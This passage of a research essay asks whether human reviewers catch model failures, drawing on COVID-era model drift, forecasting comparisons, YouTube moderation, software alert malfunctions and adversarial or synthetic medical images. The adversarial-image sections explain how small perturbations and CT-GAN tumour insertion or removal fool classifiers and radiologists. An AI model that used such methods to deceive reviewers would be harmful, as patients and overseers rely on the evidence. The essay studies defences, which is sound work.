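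Pausing the alerts may have been sensible whether or not they had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff, and that hospitals designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit a patient with COVID-19. The episode is good evidence that staff will notice a jump in their workload and that a hospital can act on what they say within weeks, but it isn't evidence that anyone detected a loss of accuracy.

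Singh described the rise in scores as common around the country. If some other hospitals kept their alerts on, researchers could compare their speed of sepsis treatment and their death rates with Michigan's. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, or even a list of which hospitals paused their alerts. The alert counts don't show which hospitals paused, because Wong and colleagues applied Michigan's threshold of 6 to every hospital's scores, whether or not nurses there were seeing alerts.

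Michigan later turned the model back on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that the hospital was using the original version for live alerts until it adopted a new one in late 2024. They tested both versions at four health systems. With thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients whom the original version flagged had sepsis. These were ordinary years, so nurses were probably used to six or more false alarms for every real case, and would have found it difficult to tell from individual alerts that the model had become worse. The complaints in 2020 had stopped a flood of alerts, but they hadn't exposed how often the model's alerts were wrong in ordinary times. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

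### How much the models got worse

In the insurance calculation, review is worth more when a shift adds many errors (a large e), but several clinical models made few extra errors for reviewers to correct during the pandemic. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a score that predicts kidney injury in intensive care up to 24 hours ahead. Its AUROC was 0.88 in development, 0.84 on patients from the pandemic, and 0.82 at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, so performance fell slightly more at new hospitals than it did during COVID-19. The Southampton admissions model and the Ontario X-ray classifier also lost little performance. A doctor who ignored all such tools in April 2020 because they seemed broken would have missed a good deal of useful advice.

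Results from Munich are more worrying. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) built 269 models to predict which surgical patients would die in hospital, using 102,666 operations from 2014 to 2019. The average AUROC was 0.92 for patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 for those from April and May, a drop much like the kidney score's. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who died, averaged over alarm thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. A doctor reviewing the flagged patients would have gone from about four false alarms per death to about 13.

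About 1% of patients died in each period, so a change in the death rate doesn't explain the fall. But the pandemic group had only 22 deaths, so the lower figure is quite uncertain.

Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving recent records more weight, training only on the last six months of data and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the decline. They conclude that "close monitoring and critical review of model predictions are necessary". Their results provide reasonable support for monitoring, but can't show that critical review would have helped, because no doctor reviewed the predictions.

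### Forecasters in competition with models

The evidence is better on how well people could predict during the pandemic without relying on a single model. Research groups sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths to public forecast hubs, whose organisers combined them into an ensemble, a kind of average of the models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, submitted forecasts from a crowd of people to a hub for 21 weeks from October 2020. Thirty-two people took part, about half of them self-described experts, and a median of six contributed to each forecast.

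Forecasters had to give ranges as well as a best guess. For a range from l to u that should contain the true number y with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Suppose someone gives 80 to 120 as an 80% range, so that 2/α is 10. If the true number is 100, the score is the width of the range, 40. If the true number is 130, the score is 40 + 10 × 10 = 140, and a more cautious forecaster who had said 70 to 135 would score 65. The hubs' measure, the weighted interval score, combines many such ranges with the error of the best guess.

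For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd did better than the ensemble of other groups' models on cases but worse on deaths. Its average score was 0.89 times the ensemble's for cases and 1.26 times for deaths, where lower is better. One episode in Germany suggests why people did well on cases. The government announced a partial lockdown on 2 November, and stricter rules on who could be tested followed on 11 November. Every method overshot when cases stopped rising, but the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues think the forecasters may have known about both changes, which would make this a national example of the broken-leg problem, where people have relevant information that a model lacks. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, and a model can estimate that relationship better than a person can.

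The forecasters were also far too confident. Their 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the true number only 55% of the time. The group was small for drawing conclusions, since most people dropped out after one forecast and the only two who took part every week were study authors.

American data don't show the same split between cases and deaths. Between January and June 2021, users of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, answered six questions about national case numbers and six about deaths. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the users' combined forecast was closer to the truth than the model ensemble's on three of the case questions and four of the death questions. On cases, the average error was about 33% for both. On deaths, it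 was 7% for the users and 10% for the models.

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined forecasts from people and models. The combined forecasts predicted cases better than the models alone, but the gain was statistically significant only with some methods of filling in missing forecasts, and there was no clear gain for deaths. Twelve questions are also too few to settle much. Overall, the COVID-19 studies suggest that a group of people did about as well as a group of models.

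### An outbreak nobody had data on

If the broken-leg argument is right, people should have the biggest advantage when a disease is new to a region and models have little data to learn from. The spread of mpox in 2022 came close to this. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, analysed 1,275 forecasts by 442 Metaculus users. Most people underestimated the outbreak, and the value they considered most likely tended to follow the latest reported count. Their combined forecast for one week ahead did worse than a model that assumed no trend.

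Two to eight weeks ahead, people beat that model and two others. But these were simple baseline models that the researchers hadn't tried to make good, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the people's forecasts were also clearly unreasonable. A week before the deadline for a question about the total number of cases in Canada, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance to a total of 38 or fewer, even though the country already had 260 and a running total should not fall. McAndrew and colleagues suspect this happened because the website used a logarithmic scale, on which a very wide range can look reasonable.

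Bosse and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that supports the same conclusion. People predicted two seasons of American flu, a familiar disease, better than models did, but they did slightly worse than models on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a virus that was largely unknown in the Americas. Two outbreaks are thin evidence, but they support Grove and Meehl's doubt that human judgement holds up better than a formula when conditions change.

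### From forecasting to reviewing

Forecasting in a crowd differs from checking a model's output. The forecasters could consult any model, but their starting point on the screen was last week's number, not a model's answer that they had to accept or reject. They made a few forecasts a week and soon learned the results, whereas a hospital doctor may see dozens of outputs a day and never learn how some of the patients fared.

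The crowd's forecast also averaged out individual mistakes. If six people make independent errors of similar size, their average has a typical error about 60% smaller than one person's. Real forecasters share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller, but in the American surveys the combined forecast was still closer to the truth than 62% of the individual ones. A reviewer usually works alone and so doesn't get this benefit. Like the radiologists who had useful clinical histories, the forecasters had information worth adding in a crisis, but their forecasts don't show whether they would have added it well with a model's answer in front of them.

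*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment that came closer to review. In the summer of 2021, 90 people could forecast cases and deaths directly, or look at a model's estimate of the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) and change it if they disagreed. A program then turned the adjusted number into forecasts of cases and deaths. The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, with the European model ensemble set at 1 and lower scores better.

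| | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People forecasting directly | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| People adjusting the model | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

On the ordinary scale, the weeks with the most cases dominate the score, while the log scale treats equal percentage errors alike. Which scale is better depends on what the forecast is for, so whether people beat the ensemble on cases depends partly on the choice of scale. But on deaths, the people who adjusted the model did about twice as badly as the ensemble on either scale.

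The design probably explains much of this. Participants could preview the cases that their change implied, but not the deaths. They also couldn't change the program's assumptions about what share of cases end in death and how long that takes. Vaccination and the new Delta variant were probably changing that share at the time. People could therefore correct one input of the model but not the part that had probably drifted, and many overrides at work have the same limit. The results also don't include the same model's unadjusted forecasts, so they can't show whether people made the forecasts better or worse.

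Kagerbauer and colleagues mention that companies had to make similar adjustments to their sales models because lockdowns changed how customers behaved. A retailer can check whether such changes help if it stores both the software's forecast and the planner's revised figure. It can then compare each with what customers bought, although empty shelves would have hidden some of the demand in 2020. This is nearly a clean test because both predictions are for the same product in the same week. Lenders could make this comparison only for the loans they granted.

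### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home and let its software remove far more videos by itself. Normally, the software flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) states that reviewers find no violation in millions of flagged videos every quarter. The company could have removed only what the remaining staff had time to check, but it chose to rely on the software, knowing that many harmless videos would be taken down. For violent extremism and child safety, it chose to accept lower accuracy.

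YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, according to Tubefilter (2020), compared with 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, as TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports. More of the people who appealed turned out to be right:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
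|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

The last row understates how often the software was wrong, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and nobody looked again at most of the others. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its penalties against a channel, for most removals that no person had reviewed, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. For comparison, Google's *Transparency Report* shows that in a later quarter YouTube removed 9.5 million videos and restored 72,000 of them, or about 8 per 1,000. Only 15% of appeals succeeded in that quarter.

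In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing more reviewers back. Mohan said that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

The figures are good evidence that the reviewers had been preventing many wrong removals. They don't show how many, because YouTube set its software to remove videos more broadly just as the reviewers left, and what people uploaded may also have changed during lockdown. In signal detection terms, the reviewers had made the whole system better at telling harmful videos from harmless ones. Without them, YouTube could only move the threshold for removal, which meant either leaving more harmful videos up or taking more harmless ones down.

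The software hadn't broken, however. YouTube had designed it to flag too much and leave the rest to human reviewers, who therefore saw wrong flags constantly. This gave them regular practice at spotting errors, which people don't get when they approve the outputs of a nearly faultless model. The episode is much stronger evidence for using human review to catch frequent, expected errors than for relying on it to catch rare ones.

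### Shifts that make no headlines

Everyone knew about COVID-19. People forecasting German case numbers, most of them in the UK, could read about the lockdown in the news, and the Michigan nurses knew why their wards had changed. Most shifts are not announced. At the German hospital where sepsis alerts became 45% more common, the increase took three years. About five of every 30 patients set off an alert at the end, compared with three or four at the start. A nurse who had been there throughout might have felt busier but could not have named the week when things changed, and one who joined halfway through would have thought the higher number was normal.

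Nurses may also be less likely to notice a fault that lowers the scores than one that raises them. They complained in 2020 because the model was giving them more work, and a fault that lowers the scores gives them less. Suppose a lost data feed halves the alerts on a ward that used to get three a day. If alerts arrive at random, the ward would have had at most one alert on about one day in five before the fault, and would have that few on more than half of days afterwards, so no single quiet day would look strange. The weekly total would fall from about 21 to about 10, which anyone keeping count would easily see, but few nurses would think to keep count.

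## Whether people can spot adversarial inputs

Nobody designs a lost data feed to escape notice, but an attacker can look for a change that people will probably miss. Experiments on how people respond to adversarial inputs address three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Immunity: does the person judge the altered input correctly when the machine doesn't?
- Detection: does the person realise that someone has altered the input?
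- Overriding: does the person replace the machine's wrong answer?

People can be immune to an alteration without detecting it. They can also detect one and still not know the right answer.

### Why a small change can flip a classifier

An image classifier turns the brightness of thousands of pixels into a probability for each label. In the best-known kind of adversarial image, every pixel changes by a tiny amount and the classifier's label changes, for example from elephant to clock. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* lists several theories. One is that classifiers behave too much like simple sums, so the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up.

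Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from 65,536 pixels and reaches a total of 3, which means a 95% probability that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog. An imperceptible change to one pixel moves the total by 0.0001. If all the pixels change in ways that push towards "dog", the total falls by about 6.6 and the probability of a cat drops to 3%. If the changes push in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.03. A person sees the same faint speckle in both cases and still recognises the cat, probably because people rely more on its overall shape.

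Another theory is that classifiers use patterns that predict the right label but that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing such patterns from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites findings that networks trained on more data better resist adversarial changes. Failure rates of classifiers from the 2010s are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the experiments' findings about people should be less outdated.

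### Whether the same changes fool people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each. In one version of the task, people had to say whether each picture showed a cat or a dog. The researchers had added speckle to some pictures so that a set of ten networks got all of them wrong. As a control, they added the same speckle upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

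People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls. The 2023 paper, which apparently uses the same data as the original study, puts the increase at four to nine percentage points. When a picture showed neither animal, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people forced to choose picked the animal it had been altered towards more than half the time.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the alterations generally didn't mislead people who had unlimited time. The later paper tested this with pictures of cats and dogs, and 50 people made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of controls. The speckle was visible in both experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have hidden useful details.

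Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much weaker alterations. People looked at two altered versions of one photo for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photo showed an omelette. With the weakest alteration, they chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network given the same kind of choice picked that version 85% of the time. People are therefore slightly sensitive to the same alterations as the networks, but they made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed.

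In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess how a machine will misclassify an image. They showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. When another group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them matched the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that this intuition could help defend against attacks.

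*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement between people and the network. With 48 labels to choose from, a person needed only two matches to count as better than chance. The average person matched the network on 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody matched it on as many as half. In a new experiment, people chose among four labels that all fitted the pattern's obvious features, such as an orange curve. They matched the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so earlier participants had probably been making educated guesses from colour and shape.

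The results also depended on the kind of alteration. Zhou and Firestone asked participants to guess how a network had misread altered handwritten digits, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that the participants were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Participants did much better with photographs altered only in one corner, choosing the network's label over a random one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The altered corner sometimes looked like a tiny version of the object named by the network's label, which probably helped. Reviewers may therefore be able to predict some of a machine's mistakes, though not reliably, and they don't need to predict those mistakes to avoid making them themselves.

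### Protection without detection

A reviewer who looks at the original evidence can stop an attack without knowing there was one. Suppose an attacker adds faint speckle to 100 scans that show tumours, and a model then calls them all healthy. A reviewer who sees only the word "healthy" has no way to find the tumours, but a radiologist who reads the scans and normally finds 90% of tumours will still find about 90, because the speckle doesn't change what they see.

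The radiologist also has to act on their own reading. If they defer to the model in half of their disagreements with it, they will miss 55 of the 100 tumours. And if the hospital sends radiologists only the scans that the model flags, none of the 100 will reach them.

An attacker can also change the evidence itself, for instance by making a healthy lung look as if it contains a tumour. A radiologist who reads that scan carefully will reach the wrong diagnosis because the reading is careful. How much protection review gives therefore depends on both the kind of alteration and what the reviewer can see:

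| What the reviewer sees | Speckle that misleads only the model | Altered evidence that also misleads people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's output | No protection | No protection |
| The altered input | Good protection, if the reviewer judges it independently | Protection only if the reviewer detects the alteration |
| Other evidence, such as the patient or an earlier scan | Depends on the quality of that evidence | Depends on the quality of that evidence |

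### Scans with tumours added or removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to add tumours to lung scans or remove them. They asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that 60 had been altered. The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans. But they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. One radiologist mentioned some noise in one scan, and the other two reported nothing unusual. The alterations fooled a prize-winning screening model about as often.

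The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 96% to 90% for removed ones. The paper's introduction instead gives 60% and 87% for the warned radiologists. There were only five scans of each kind, so these figures are rough. The radiologists also suspected some genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think that radiologists this unsure might not report an alteration.

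The warning helped least with scans from which a tumour had been removed. Missing this alteration would probably do the most damage, because the patient gets no further tests. The radiologists recommended follow-up for every patient with an added tumour, and further tests might reveal the deception.

Cruder forgeries were easier to detect. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten, but also called three of ten real tumours fake. An attacker with poor tools may therefore fail against a forewarned reviewer, but patients could be harmed if the reviewer dismisses their real tumours as fake.

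Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, made similar alterations to mammograms. Their diagnostic model misclassified 69% of the altered versions of 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists judged whether images were real or fake, without making a diagnosis. After two rounds of 100 real mammograms each, they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions before judging 440 new images.

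| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified before training | Fakes identified after | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

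Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside. The table supports this clearly only for the one with 12 years' experience. The radiologist with 13 years' experience identified more fakes after training but also rejected more real images. Their d′, a measure of the ability to tell real from fake, was about 0.4 before and after training, so they had only become more suspicious. Those with 14 and 7 years' experience identified about as many fakes as before.

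The test's artificial conditions may have made detection harder, because the images had roughly half their original resolution and the radiologists had no patient histories or earlier mammograms. Zhou and colleagues expect that radiologists with those records would notice if an attacker had replaced an entire image, but they think changes to one part of a genuine image are harder to catch.

### Synthetic X-rays, receipts and faces

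Image generators can now produce a whole X-ray or photograph from a short description. Showing people such images tests whether they notice that their evidence is fake, though the images aren't necessarily attacks on a model.

RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them made by ChatGPT. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that only seven noticed the fakes without being told to look for them. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they could tell real from fake 75% of the time on average. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on real and fake images alike, so reading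 the fakes evidently gave them little reason for suspicion.

Images from newer generators may be harder to detect. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists identified 45% of synthetic chest X-rays and correctly accepted 92% of real ones. They identified 56% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34% of those based on a real person's X-ray. They did better when comparing a fake they had missed with a real X-ray of the same disease, but reviewers rarely have such a pair.

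In this experiment's main test, fake X-rays outnumbered real ones by four to one, with each combination of generator and method supplying a quarter of the fakes. If one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, the same detection rates would produce about 170 false alarms for every fake identified.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people could tell real photographs from synthetic ones, using the kinds of images submitted in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They showed 136 members of the public 20 images each, half of them synthetic, from a set of 1,400. People were right 65% of the time. They were especially suspicious of receipts, calling 51% of the real ones fake while missing 29% of the fake ones. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%, but this doesn't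 mean that looking carefully makes people worse, since hard images probably take longer.

None of the models called a real photograph fake, but on average they identified only 6% of images from the hardest generator as fake, compared with 49% for people. Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, which suggests that combining the two might help. If their errors on the hardest images were independent, people and an average model together would identify about 52% of the fakes, only three points more than people alone. The models' errors were strongly related to one another, so adding more models would help less than if their errors were independent.

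Newer models do much better on some images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on the same set of portraits. The best models from June 2026 matched people in their twenties and thirties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 66% for those in their sixties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every synthetic portrait but also misclassified 23% of real photographs as fake.

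| Images | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays made by ChatGPT (RSNA) | 75% | 57% to 85% |
| Photographs for disputes (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 66% to 79% |
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 85% | 58% to 93% |

The models' figures for photographs and portraits weight real and synthetic images equally, so a model can't score well by calling every image real. The models differ between rows, and those in the X-ray study are much older than those in the portrait study.

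Results also depend heavily on the generator. Kim and colleagues' synthetic portraits came from generators available in July 2025. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that six models identified an average of only 50.4% of faces made by the newer Gemini 3. People's scores vary just as much. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% on deliberately difficult pictures. But *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that faces from newer generators are not always harder for people to detect. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing its reviewers and detection software on new fakes, because good results on last year's fakes may not apply to them.

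### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measured whether people override a model's wrong answer, because participants judged altered or synthetic images without seeing a model's answer. The closest evidence comes from the studies in which researchers planted errors in a model's advice. Clinicians in those studies coped better with extreme doses than with plausible wrong diagnoses, and an attacker who can choose the model's wrong answer will presumably choose a plausible one.

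A reviewer who detects an alteration must still decide what to do next. A radiologist who realises that someone has tampered with a scan doesn't know what the original showed, so they have to reject both the model's answer and their own reading, then order a new scan or find the original file. That requires time and authority, and a false alarm could delay treatment for a patient with a real tumour.

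All of these experiments used images, where a forgery may leave visible signs. But a false income on a loan application can look exactly like a true one, so a reviewer can detect it only by checking it against information the applicant didn't supply, for example by calling the employer.

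## Who noticed when deployed systems went wrong

Experimenters know which errors they planted, but nobody has a list of the errors in a system in everyday use, so a failure is recorded only if someone notices it. The documented cases can still be compared by what broke, how long people worked with the faulty system, who noticed, and what alerted them. The most detailed cases concern reminders in hospital software. These reminders follow fixed rules instead of a fitted model, but like fitted models, they depend on coded patient data, and doctors see only the result.

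### Four faults at a Boston hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They could read the source code and alert logs and interview the developers. They measured each fault by using the alert counts from before and after it to predict how many alerts a working system would have produced.

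The first fault concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. A reminder was supposed to appear if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent thyroid test. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and new patients wouldn't have qualified for a reminder for a year, so the fault had no effect at first. Then the number of reminders slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

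In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the software for a different study when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. By then, the system had issued 23,519 reminders instead of the expected 33,293, a shortfall of 29%. If reminders were needed at a steady rate and none were missed in the first year, the shortfall over the remaining 27 months was about 42%.

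This chance discovery led the researchers to plot the history of all 201 active alerts. They immediately noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, and had left both blank, so no child could meet them. The researchers suspect that this person meant to edit a different rule. Over 850 days, the system failed to issue about 177,000 reminders, or 208 a day, though several could be for the same child.

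Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have helped hide the gap. Somebody eventually removed the two conditions without recording it in the change log. That person may have noticed the fault or may only have been tidying up. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

The other two faults produced too many reminders. A software upgrade intended only to tidy the code caused the system to issue 1.24 million reminders in a few days, more than three times the expected number. It recommended a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the fault within days.

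The last fault began when a server restarted and a drug-classification service stopped recognising antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, which help prevent clots. The system then recommended an antiplatelet drug for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. Users began reporting this almost immediately, but the fault lasted 19 days because the technical teams couldn't find the cause. The recommendation appeared 94,343 times during that period, instead of about 24,751.

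Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions when the hospital's safety leaders and software developers did not. Even when a fault has no report on file, doctors may have noticed it and complained without word reaching anyone who could fix it.

### How hospitals learn of faults

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction. They could give several answers when asked how they had found them:

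| How they found malfunctions | Officers, of 29 |
|---|---|
| Reports from users | 24 |
| Their own use of the system | 14 |
| Ongoing testing | 9 |
| Reviewing reports of how alerts performed | 6 |

The review *Using automated methods to detect safety problems with health information technology* likewise describes clinicians' reports as the main way hospitals discover software problems. It adds that these reports often come long after the problems occur and that many problems go undetected.

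The survey asked only about malfunctions that somebody had found, so it can make users look better at detecting faults than they are. Suppose a hospital has ten faults that add alerts and ten that remove them. Users report eight of the first kind and none of the second, and testing finds one more. Users would have reported eight of the nine known faults, or 89%, but only 40% of all twenty. The officers seem to have suspected that some malfunctions were being missed. Eighteen of them were "not very" or "not at all" confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. The sample was small and came from a professional mailing list, so the exact figures mean little.

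### Finding the same faults by counting alerts

A program that counts alerts can detect a malfunction without anyone complaining. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six such programs on alerts known to have malfunctioned at the same Boston hospital, including the lead and thyroid reminders. Five of the programs detected the faults in the lead reminder and in a reminder about pneumococcal vaccination for adults with weak immune systems. Only the sixth detected the thyroid fault.

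This is about as close as the evidence comes to directly comparing users with monitors. No user report is on record for the lead reminder in 850 days, while five standard statistical methods could detect the fault in the counts. The thyroid result is less encouraging, because a hospital would have needed to be running the right program, and in 2009 it could not have known which one that was. Ray and colleagues also tested the programs on faults that people had already found, which shows that the evidence was in the logs but not that anyone would have acted on it at the time.

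Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, came closer to real conditions. Their program looked for changes using only the last 14 days of counts, after allowing for quiet weekends. Besides testing it on real faults, they altered the counts of healthy alerts by known amounts. They scored each method on a combination of delay and false alarms, with lower scores better:

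| Change in the number of alerts | Their best method | Alarms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.39 | 2.37 |
| Halved | 0.57 | 2.36 |
| Up by a fifth | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| Down by a sixth | 1.89 | 2.19 |

The program detected a halving almost as easily as a doubling, which is its main advantage over people, who tend to react to the doubling. It was only slightly better than chance at detecting small changes.

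### An unreported doubling in Oregon

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues repeated the Boston search at Oregon Health and Science University, which used software from Epic Systems. An expert looked at five years of graphs for 226 alerts and picked out 21 that seemed odd. After talking to analysts, pharmacists and clinicians, the researchers confirmed that four were malfunctions. They found innocent explanations for eight others and could not explain the remaining nine.

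Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four. Three of them had silenced an alert:

- A prompt to use the hospital's safety procedure when ordering enoxaparin, a blood thinner, fell from at least 60 a month to fewer than ten after a routine update to the drug list.
- A reminder to give flu vaccinations before discharge was missing for two whole winters, because staff switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on.
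- A warning about cancer patients with no recorded height, which doctors need for calculating many chemotherapy doses, stopped in 2014 because it was tied to a department that was no longer active in the software.

The fourth had the opposite effect. A reminder about antiplatelet drugs appeared at least twice as often, up from around 200 times a month, after an edit that should have made it rarer. Nobody reported it, although users in Boston had reported a very similar fault almost at once. This is probably because the Oregon fault was much smaller. It added about seven reminders a day across a 576-bed hospital, while the Boston fault added about 3,700. People seem to complain about extra alerts only when they individually get enough of them to be annoyed.

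The comparison is a little unfair to users. A fault that a nurse reports on Monday and an analyst fixes on Tuesday barely shows in the monthly counts, so a search through old counts mostly finds the faults that users missed.

Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, which flag a count outside its usual range. The charts flagged 62 of the 154 alerts with a stable enough history, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out from that group. They detected three of the four confirmed malfunctions, but not the missing flu reminder, which only the expert found, using graphs. Sixty-two flagged alerts in five years is about one a month, which a hospital could reasonably investigate. The nine unexplained cases suggest that some investigations would not find a cause, especially years after the event.

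### Seven years of doubtful heart-risk scores

All the faults so far changed the number of alerts. In the next case, scores kept appearing at the normal rate, but some of them were wrong. The scores came from QRISK2, a formula that general practitioners in England used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. SystmOne, a records system made by TPP, had a built-in QRISK2 calculator that filled in the patient's details automatically.

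According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, TPP discovered in April 2016 that the QRisk2 calculator was misreading some of the codes in patients' records. Scores from as early as 2009 may have been wrong. Digital Health reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, said that the errors could make a score too high or too low, and that the overall risk to patients was low.

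As with EuroSCORE's drift, doctors had little chance of noticing this from the scores. If the calculator gave a risk of 9% to 100 patients whose true risk was 12%, they would have three more heart attacks or strokes in ten years than predicted. A drift detector might also have missed the errors, because if they were there from the start, it would have had no period of correct scores to compare with.

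A much simpler check, comparing the calculator's scores with those from the online version, would probably have worked. According to the letter, doctors got a correct score if they used the online version or if they cleared the calculator and typed in the details themselves. Anyone who had put a few dozen patients through both versions could have found the fault in an afternoon, provided that enough of the patients had an affected code. They would have had to think of doing this while everything appeared normal, but they wouldn't have needed outcomes or a sense that a particular score looked wrong.

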